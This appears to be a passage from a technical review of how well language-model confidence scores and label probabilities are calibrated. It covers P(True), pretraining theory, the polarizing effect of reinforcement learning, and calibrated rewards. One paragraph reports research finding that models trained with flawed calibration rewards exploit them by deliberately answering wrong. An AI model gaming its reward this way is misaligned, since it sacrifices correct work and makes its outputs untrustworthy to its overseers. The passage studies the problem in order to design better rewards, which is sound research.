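These results depended on having a concrete correct answer among the options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration for that option became much worse. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not help. This matters for any label set that includes a label such as "unknown" or "out of scope". Jev also failed to give that kind of label to some requests that needed it.

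Kadavath and colleagues then turned the multiple-choice questions into true-or-false ones. For each question, they presented the correct answer and one random wrong answer separately as a "proposed answer", and the model had to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near 0 and 1. Overconfidence there is a problem because people are least likely to check answers with extreme scores.

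### P(True) on the model's own answers

That test used random wrong answers, which are easier to reject than a model's own mistakes. In a harder test, Kadavath and colleagues had the models answer trivia questions, do arithmetic, supply a missing word in a story, solve mathematical word problems and write short programs. Each model then judged its own answer in the same true-or-false format. The probability it gave to "True" is called P(True).

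Without worked examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. For the largest model, correct answers still clearly tended to have higher values than wrong ones, although on arithmetic nearly all answers scored above 0.5. Comparing an answer's score with those of other answers could therefore have been informative, even though taking a score of 0.55 at face value would have been misleading.

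Twenty worked examples made P(True) reasonably well calibrated. They improved calibration more than they improved AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before it judged one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

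Kadavath and colleagues suggest two reasons why it is hard for a model to check its own answers. Those answers may lie close to the model's boundary between valid and invalid, or the model may be overconfident about them. In line with the first explanation, answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the model judging them.

Their results also show that comparing calibration across models can be misleading. On the hardest tasks, the small models got almost everything wrong and gave almost everything a low P(True). They therefore had good calibration and good Brier scores, even though they could only predict failure.

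In a related experiment, models learned to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. For an obscure question about which state had established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the predicted chance of success was 18 percent. It rose to 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. A confidence score that works well on one task may work badly on another. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on filling in missing words in stories. Training on several kinds of task raised the AUROC on the story task to 0.853.

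Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model post-trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. It looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two labels, this temperature turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.86 and one of 0.95 into 0.76. The answers keep the same order of confidence, so error AUROC does not change. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this method could not repair.

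### Why predicting text could produce calibrated scores

A model trained to predict the next token isn't explicitly rewarded for calibration, so it isn't obvious why its confidence should be calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that miscalibration would leave the training loss higher than it needs to be.

Take all two-label questions on which a model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.70, and suppose that label is right only 60 percent of the time. The average loss (the negative log probability of the correct label) over these questions is

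$$-0.6\ln 0.70 - 0.4\ln 0.30 = 0.696$$

If the model gave the same labels 0.60 instead, the average loss would be 0.673. Lowering the confidence to 0.60 whenever it is 0.70 is a simple change that would have reduced the loss. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so it should already have made the change.

The same reasoning works at any level of confidence. Let $c$ be the confidence and $a$ the accuracy of the answers at that level, and add a small number $\tau$ to the logit of the chosen label in each of them. The average loss $\ell$ then changes at the rate

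$$\left.\frac{d\ell}{d\tau}\right|_{\tau=0} = c - a$$

Lowering the logit reduces the loss when confidence exceeds accuracy, and raising it reduces the loss when confidence is below accuracy. If the two are equal, no small change to the logit reduces the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally, for answers of any length, that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence can lower its loss.

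The proof does not show that real models reach this state. To argue that they do, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and they cite proofs of weaker versions of this claim. The assumption is quite plausible for one-token labels, because the logits already contain the model's confidence when it chooses the label. With longer answers, the model would need to be able to predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to reach each possible answer.

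Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on open-ended questions because others had already studied multiple-choice questions, which are a special case of it. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, models with only pretraining were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning.

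The argument does not cover training with a different objective, such as reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The pretrained version and the one further trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between responses. Written reasoning can also break calibration. The section on later training covers both effects.

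The data must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration there when the model was shown lettered answer options, so data that differs from typical text does not always make the scores miscalibrated. They also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from what people write.

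The argument also does not show that confidence will reveal errors. A model that could not distinguish easy questions from hard ones would minimise its loss by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The first invented model in the table above does this, and its error AUROC is 0.5.

### Chat models whose scores are wrong but useful

The theory does not apply to models that have been through post-training, which are the models most people use. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on 21,407 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, using two phrasings. It measured a model's confidence as the probability of the letter the model chose, without dividing by the label mass.

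The models were consistently overconfident. Plaut and colleagues revised the study to cover 15 models, adding GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and found that most models gave probabilities above 0.95 even when they were right only 60 percent of the time. More accurate models were not better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21 in the earlier version and −0.07 in the revised one, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

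Error AUROC, in contrast, rose with accuracy. The correlation was 0.83 in the earlier version, which included these models:

| Model | Accuracy | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

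For GPT-4 Turbo, a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one about 86 times in 100. For Falcon 7B, confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A model's accuracy was only a rough guide to how well its confidence exposed errors. SOLAR, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral were about equally accurate, yet confidence exposed errors much better in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in the other two. The number of parameters was an even weaker guide.

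The type of question also mattered. The average error AUROC was 0.579 on WinoGrande, compared with 0.719 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. WinoGrande items test whether a model can work out who or what a sentence refers to. In one of them, Neil tells Craig that he has to look after a child because one of the two did it last time, and the model must say which one did. Accuracy on WinoGrande was similar to that on several other datasets, but right answers were unusually hard to tell from wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.777 on WinoGrande.

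To show that the ranking has practical value, Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold chosen using only 20 questions with known answers. A correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned none, and a wrong answer lost two. Abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2, where 100 is perfect. When a wrong answer lost only one point, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only from 73.3 to 73.6. The weakest models gained the most, but their gains mean little because a model that is usually wrong can improve its score by hardly ever answering.

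With calibrated scores, none of those 20 questions would be necessary. A user who could tolerate a 1 percent error rate would accept every label scored above 0.99. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration because it doesn't make the scores meaningful. This objection is fair when nobody can check any answers. But a business that sorts thousands of support tickets can usually check a few dozen, and scores that rank answers well but are poorly calibrated are then more useful than calibrated scores that hardly vary.

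### Measurements from 2026

Model developers rarely publish calibration results, which would show whether their models' scores match how often the models are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none of them included any. The best evidence on label probabilities therefore comes from open-weight models and from decision models such as Jev.

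Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. The table shows four of the six pairs, with the tuned versions used in their normal chat format:

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
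| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |

The tuned models were more accurate but worse calibrated in every case. For the two Gemma models, the ECE was almost the same as the error rate, which was 25.5 percent for the larger model and 41.9 percent for the smaller. The ECE and error rate are this close when a model gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 1.

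Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured P(True), asking the models about each of the four options in turn. The pretrained Gemma 3 4B was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.021, but its scores were hardly useful. Its Brier score was 0.188, and a program that answered 0.25 every time would get 0.1875, since one option in four is correct. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE of 0.027 but a Brier score of 0.099, so its scores did help to separate correct options from wrong ones.

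P(True) was also 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own earlier reply than when the same answer came from the user. Kadavath and colleagues had suspected this kind of overconfidence, but their models had no explicit way to distinguish their own text from other text, whereas the chat format marks who wrote each message. When a model checks its own label, putting that label in the user's message may therefore give a better calibrated score.

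Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, are more pessimistic than Plaut and colleagues. They tested up to 20 models from five providers and found that many instruction-tuned ones put nearly all the probability on one label whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception. ECE was higher on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on factual ones. When the models wrote long answers and then judged them, P(True) was often close to 1 and had no meaningful relation to correctness.

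Müller and colleagues conclude that such polarized scores no longer contain the information needed to detect errors, so no later correction can restore it. Plaut and colleagues had concluded that post-training distorts this information without erasing it. The two studies measured different things. Müller and colleagues used reliability diagrams and ECE but not AUROC, and a reliability diagram does not show the order of scores within a bin. For example, the invented model that scores right answers at 0.99 and wrong ones at 0.95 would appear in a ten-bin diagram as a single overconfident point, even though its scores separate every right answer from every wrong one.

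The diagrams therefore don't rule out that scores near 1 rank answers usefully, but they do show that ECE can be misleading. A model that scores nearly every answer about 0.97 and is right 97 percent of the time will have an ECE close to zero, even if its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For long written answers, the finding that P(True) was uninformative is stronger evidence against the method than the results of Plaut and colleagues, who tested only short multiple-choice replies.

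Commercial models that don't provide label probabilities can still estimate their own chance of being right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's results on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates were miscalibrated, but their AUROC was 0.714, so they tended to be higher for the conjectures the model solved. The reliability of a model's confidence can differ greatly even between models of the same generation from the same company. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had one of 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 for a constant confidence of 0.5.

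## How later training and written reasoning change the probabilities

Many post-trained models give nearly every label a confidence close to 1. A common explanation is reinforcement learning. Separately, when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text has usually determined the label by the time the program reads the label's probability.

### How a reward for correct answers pushes probabilities towards 1

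Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, and Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, both argue that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident. The argument has four premises:

1. The reward is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, whatever probability the model gave the label.
2. Some items look alike to the model although their correct labels differ.
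3. Training keeps moving the probabilities in the direction that raises the average reward.
4. Nothing else in the training holds the probabilities back.

Suppose the model cannot tell the items in a group apart, and "true" is right for 60 percent of them. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to "true". It answers "true" with probability $q$ and is then right 60 percent of the time. Otherwise it answers "false" and is right 40 percent of the time. The expected reward is

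$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This rises steadily with $q$, so the best value of $q$ is 1. The model then always answers "true" with full confidence but is wrong 40 percent of the time.

Pretraining instead rewards the log probability of the correct label, known as the logarithmic score. Its expected value, $0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q)$, is highest at the true frequency, $q = 0.6$:

| Probability of "true" | Expected reward for correctness | Expected logarithmic score |
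|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 0.80 | 0.560 | −0.778 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | −1.848 |
| 1.00 | 0.600 | −∞ |

The two scores lead to different probabilities only because the model cannot tell some items apart. If it could recognise the correct label of every item, a probability of 1 on that label would be accurate, and both scores would lead to it. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected reward on a single question is highest when all the probability is on a correct reply. This is not yet overconfidence, but they add that such extreme probabilities carry over to similar inputs, where the same answer may be wrong.

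Developers often do include a restraint, in the form of a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) at weight $\beta$, the best $q$ in the example satisfies

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{0.2}{\beta}$$

where $q_0$ is the starting probability. If $q_0$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best $q$ is 0.92. In their own experiment, Xie and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which would allow $q$ to become indistinguishable from 1. A penalty that small leaves the length of training as the main limit.

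Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works differently. It trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and rewards it for widening the gap between them relative to the starting model. Xie and colleagues argue that this also produces overconfidence, because the loss never compares the label's probability with how often the label is right. The example shows how large the effect can be. If "true" is the preferred label in 60 percent of the pairs and the starting model is undecided, the DPO loss is lowest when

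$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

Here $\beta$ is a DPO setting, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.05. The log odds are then 8.1, so $q$ is 0.9997. The poorly calibrated Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues compared with its pretrained and imitation-trained counterparts had also been trained with DPO.

### Whether the fault lies in the reward

The argument depends on what the reward measures, so a different reward could give a different result. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. They rewarded it with

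$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the best stated confidence is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. In the 60 percent case, "true" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and "false" with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. The model therefore does best by choosing the likelier label and stating its real chance of being right.

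Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, "true" at 0.6 earns −0.24, while an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "banana", earns 0 if the model gives it a confidence of 0. "Banana" also scores higher if the logarithmic score is added to the correctness reward, because "true" at 0.6 then earns 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works when the scoring rule, like the Brier score, has a suitable upper limit on the penalty.

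Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out more generally which rewards encourage deliberate errors. For example, the Brier term must not count more than the correctness term. If it counts double and a model has a 30 percent chance of being right, its best answer has an expected reward of −0.12, and it would earn a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong. Their experiments showed that models trained with flawed rewards exploit them on at least some questions in ordinary datasets.

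Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence needed to answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
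| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The ECE of the model trained on correctness alone equalled its error rate, which suggests that it stated a confidence near 1 almost every time. Its stated confidence had an error AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the ECE only to 0.34. The model trained with the calibrated reward reached an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

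The calibrated reward may reduce accuracy somewhat on harder problems. When Ma and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 32.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent when the model was also required to state its confidence but received the ordinary reward. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the difference was much smaller, 56.5 against 57.4 percent. They attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals, because changes that make an overconfident model more accurate tend to raise its confidence as well, while calibration requires lowering it.

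To fix this, they apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and a separate calibration reward only to the stated confidence. This gave an average accuracy of 60.8 percent and an ECE of 0.128. Tan and colleagues object that the calibration reward, which is based on the absolute difference between confidence and success, is not a proper scoring rule. In the 60 percent case, the expected difference from single right-or-wrong outcomes is $0.6 - 0.2c$, so the reward again favours a confidence of 1. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing in the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models state only a few confidence values, which gives reinforcement learning little variety to work with. A round of supervised training beforehand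 improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce calibrated confidence. They do not show that the label probabilities of most existing models are calibrated because, as Damani and colleagues note, almost all successful reasoning training has used the plain correctness reward. The experiments also trained a confidence that the model writes down, which is different from the probability of the answer. In the model trained on correctness alone, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. Its error AUROC was 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of the specially trained stated confidence, but only 0.52 on mathematics. For a fixed label set, developers can apply a proper score directly to the label probabilities, as TypeSafe reportedly does for Jev, or use supervised training with the logarithmic score and no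 reinforcement learning.

### Early evidence from GPT-4 and census questions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early example of the change. As Müller and colleagues recount, the pretrained and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, but the ECE was higher after post-training. The report did not examine how the distribution of scores had changed. The accuracy of high-scoring answers could also differ greatly between models. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers with a probability of about 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 55 percent of the time for GPT-3.5.

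Exam questions are a weak test of calibration, because a model that answers nearly all of them correctly should be nearly certain. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used questions that nobody could answer with certainty. They gave 17 models descriptions of people from the US census, including facts such as age and sex, and asked questions such as whether the person's income was above or below $50,000. People with the same description have different incomes, so even a perfect predictor would often have to give an intermediate probability. This is a real example of the case in which "true" is right 60 percent of the time.

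The probabilities for the two answer letters ranked people well, but almost none of the models were calibrated. Pretrained models were too uncertain, so pretraining alone does not guarantee calibration on every kind of question. Instruction-tuned models were too certain. Their probabilities were close to 0 or 1 however uncertain the outcome was, a pattern Cruz and colleagues called polarization. This result alone does not show that reinforcement learning causes polarization, because "instruction-tuned" models may have been through several kinds of training.

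### Five models on seven tasks

Xie and colleagues tested whether label probabilities from current open-weight models could still expose errors. Four of their tasks ask for a label. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five options, AG News requires sorting articles into four subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible of four endings. In the other three tasks, the model wrote an answer to a mathematics or trivia question and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was correct, which is a version of P(True). The table gives error AUROC followed by ECE for the label tasks:

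| Model | BoolQ | CommonsenseQA | AG News | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.817 / 0.149 | 0.803 / 0.196 | 0.750 / 0.132 | 0.809 / 0.182 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.778 / 0.100 | 0.847 / 0.124 | 0.710 / 0.155 | 0.857 / 0.102 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.788 / 0.154 | 0.756 / 0.295 | 0.718 / 0.211 | 0.698 / 0.357 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.747 / 0.129 | 0.820 / 0.200 | 0.683 / 0.179 | 0.804 / 0.181 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.826 / 0.037 | 0.833 / 0.025 | 0.809 / 0.086 | 0.827 / 0.016 |

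Confidence helped predict errors in every model and task, although the Qwen and Gemma models were badly calibrated. GLM-4 was well calibrated on all four label tasks, with an ECE below 0.09, but not on P(True), where its ECE was 0.315 when judging its own trivia answers.

Some of these AUROC values depend on dividing the chosen label's probability by the label mass. On BoolQ, the raw probability gave Gemma 3 4B an error AUROC of 0.457, worse than guessing, and the division raised it to 0.788. The division made little difference for GLM-4 and lowered the larger Qwen model's BoolQ AUROC from 0.796 to 0.778.

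Xie and colleagues also sorted the BoolQ answers of Qwen3 4B by confidence into ten groups of equal size. They did the same after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers using the same loss as pretraining. Five of the ten groups are shown here:

| Group, from lowest confidence | Original confidence | Original accuracy | Confidence after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
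|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | 55.1% | 0.607 | 58.1% |
| 2 | 1.000 | 64.5% | 0.755 | 75.2% |
| 3 | 1.000 | 72.8% | 0.849 | 84.4% |
| 5 | 1.000 | 88.1% | 0.933 | 94.8% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 99.7% | 0.990 | 99.4% |

In nine of the original model's ten groups, the average confidence rounds to 1.000, yet accuracy across those groups ranges from 64.5 to 99.7 percent. The useful differences are beyond the third decimal place. Probabilities of 0.9996 and 0.99999 both round to 100 percent, but their log odds are 7.8 and 11.5. Programs that use such a model should therefore store log probabilities for both labels rather than a rounded confidence.

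This result also bears on a disagreement about post-trained scores. Plaut and colleagues found that these scores still rank answers, while Müller and colleagues consider polarized scores impossible to repair. Müller and colleagues argue that once the gap between two logits is very large, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but in Qwen3 4B those differences clearly were not mostly noise.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with GRPO and DPO

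To compare training methods, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data, with 5,000 examples per task and 1,600 training steps. One of the methods was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. It samples several replies to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The figures are averages over the seven tasks:

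| Model | Accuracy | Error AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both measures greatly. On BoolQ, it mainly improved calibration, with ECE falling from 0.149 to 0.013 while AUROC rose only from 0.817 to 0.839. For mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers, because training on the mathematics dataset's original solutions had lowered accuracy on that dataset from 92.5 to 83.1 percent. Training on the model's own solutions raised mathematics accuracy to 94.6 percent.

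The averages do not fully support the claim in the paper's summary that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Compared with the original model, GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and lowered ECE by 0.028, which is about what a gain of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy would produce if confidence stayed near 1. DPO did lower AUROC, most of all on mathematics, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The rejected reply in each mathematics training pair was empty, so the pairs could teach the model little about telling right solutions from wrong ones.

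The starting point also limits what the comparison can prove, because GRPO was already the last stage of Qwen3's original training, according to Xie and colleagues. The experiment therefore tests whether more reinforcement learning makes a polarized model worse, and whether supervised training can repair it. It provides strong evidence that supervised training can repair the model, but only on the kinds of task that the training covered. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the original polarization is much weaker.

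Xie and colleagues then used the scores to decide when a model should retrieve documents. The model first answered a trivia question from memory and judged its own answer. If the probability of "Yes" was below a threshold, the program retrieved documents, had the model answer again and kept the answer with the higher confidence. The original model's accuracy rose by 17.8 percentage points when the program always retrieved documents, and by 9.1 points when it did so only for the 25 percent of questions where the model's confidence was lowest.

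After supervised fine-tuning, a threshold of 0.7 led to retrieval for 58 percent of questions and gained 18.8 of the 19.8 points available, or 95 percent. Fine-tuning mainly made it easier to control the retrieval rate by changing the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval from 1.6 to 83.5 percent in the fine-tuned model, but only from 25.0 to 30.6 percent in the original. At similar retrieval rates, the gains were close. The fine-tuned model gained 8.3 points at 19.4 percent, and the original gained 7.9 points at 21.5 percent. The reported thresholds stop at 0.9, and values between 0.9 and 1 might have given the original model some of the higher retrieval rates it was missing.

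### Polarization across model families

Müller and colleagues looked for polarization in models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, including pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. The models answered about 25,000 multiple-choice questions, ranging from factual recall to graduate-level science. Software restricted each answer to the letter A, B, C or D.

Polarization differs from overconfidence. A model can be polarized without being overconfident if it gives 0.99 to every answer and is right 99 percent of the time. A model that gives 0.80 to answers that are right 60 percent of the time is overconfident but not polarized. Instruction tuning does not always cause polarization, since Mistral's instruction-tuned models showed little of it. The comparison with pretrained models is less even than it looks, because all models had the same prompt format. Before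 the probabilities were restricted to the four answer letters, the pretrained models put an average of only 24 percent of their probability on those letters, compared with 99 percent for the tuned models.

The ECE of a polarized model mostly reflects how hard the questions are, so the model can look well calibrated on easy questions. In the results of Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 30B had an error rate of 16.5 percent and an ECE of 0.155 on AG News. When it judged its own answers to school mathematics problems, its error rate was 3.6 percent and its ECE was 0.026.

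ECE can improve during training even as confidence scores become more extreme. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less between answers. Accuracy rose even more, from 27.5 to 42.5 percent, so ECE fell from 0.461 to 0.370. But error AUROC also fell, from 0.750 to 0.736, which means the scores became slightly worse at separating errors from correct answers. Reporting only the ECE would make the scores look better.

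The label probabilities of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, differed by company. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their final label probabilities were polarized. Magistral's reasoning often did not end, so Müller and colleagues cut it off and added a sentence to get a letter answer, which makes that result less representative of normal use. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models compared several options and kept more of their probability on the alternatives. They were calibrated about as well as the pretrained models, or better.

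Müller and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods explain the split, but the companies have not disclosed enough to test this. The reward argument fits the distilled DeepSeek models in the test. DeepSeek made them by training Llama and Qwen models to imitate reasoning written by the larger R1, and imitation training uses the logarithmic score. The argument fits the Qwen3 reasoning model less well if, as Xie and colleagues say of Qwen3 models in general, its training ended with GRPO. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward may therefore encourage polarization without guaranteeing it.

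### What a label probability means after written reasoning

When a model reasons first, the program reads the label's probability after a particular reasoning text. Another run on the same item may produce a different text and a different label. The probability of a label $y$ for an item $x$ is the average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

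Suppose ten runs produce ten reasoning texts. Six of them end with "true" at a probability of 0.99, and four end with "false" at 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for "true". The average for "true" is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.99 + 4 \times 0.01}{10} = 0.598$$

The model is therefore about 60 percent likely to answer "true", but no single run shows a value near 0.60. If the correct label is "true", four runs in ten return the wrong label with a confidence of 0.99. The score from one run measures how clearly the label follows from the text just before it, so a wrong label can score high if it follows from a mistake in the reasoning.

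Damani and colleagues give this as the reason an answer's probability is poorly calibrated after reasoning. The same effect can appear in stated confidence. They sampled several replies to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each different answer, and added up the averages. For answers that exclude each other, the total should be at most 1. In the ten-run example, if the model stated 0.99 each time, the total for the two answers would be 1.98. After training with the calibrated reward, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets, so the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

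Reasoning also weakens the theoretical case for expecting pretrained models to be calibrated, because a model may not be able to predict its own answers before working through the steps. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest testing this by giving the model a little extra training to predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. If it cannot learn to do this, there is little reason to expect its answers to be calibrated.

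### Repeated sampling and stated confidence

The average over reasoning texts is too large a sum to calculate exactly, but counting the labels from repeated runs gives an estimate. If the true share is $p$ and there are $n$ runs, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.6$, the standard error is 0.15 with 10 runs and 0.11 with 20. Twenty runs could easily give from 8 to 16 "true" labels. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 requires 96 runs.

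When the model answers without written reasoning, sampling adds no information if the program can read the label probabilities. Each reply is a random draw from those probabilities, so 20 replies only roughly estimate a number that one request returns exactly. Sampling also ranks polarized scores poorly. Labels with probabilities of 0.9996 and 0.99999 will both almost always appear 20 times out of 20, which hides the difference that Xie and colleagues found useful. If the program always takes the most probable token, all 20 replies will agree even when the label's probability is 0.51.

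When a model reasons before answering, repeated runs can differ in ways that the label probability from a single run doesn't show. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long replies from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with ten replies to each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately. Their consistency score for a reply was the share of the other nine that reached the same conclusion. This score was well calibrated across models and kinds of question, while P(True) and stated confidence were not.

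This is somewhat surprising, because a reward for the final answer is also highest when every reasoning text ends in the likelier label, so reinforcement learning should make repeated runs agree too often. Xie and colleagues expect sampling to work badly on such models for this reason. The better result may be because training can change a label's probability by shifting a single logit, but has to change the reasoning to change the share of reasoning texts that end in that label.

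Agreement between runs does not always show whether a label is correct. If the model makes the same mistake every time, a wrong label gets a score of 1. If a question has two reasonable readings, the runs may disagree although each answer is right under one of them. The method also takes a lot of computation. Replies to the graduate-level science questions averaged about 2,400 tokens, so checking one answer with ten runs uses some 24,000 tokens. A decision model could, in principle, use less. If it learns from the final labels of many reasoning runs with the logarithmic score, the best probability it can give a label is the share of runs that ended in that label. A single reading could then return the 0.60 that otherwise takes many runs to estimate.

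Asking a model to state its confidence takes much less computation than sampling, but studies disagree on how well it works. In the census experiment, Cruz and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were much better calibrated when they wrote a probability as a number than when they chose between two letters, though the written numbers ranked people slightly less well. Müller and colleagues found that models kept to a few high values, which had no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models. Reasoning models such as gpt-oss did somewhat better.

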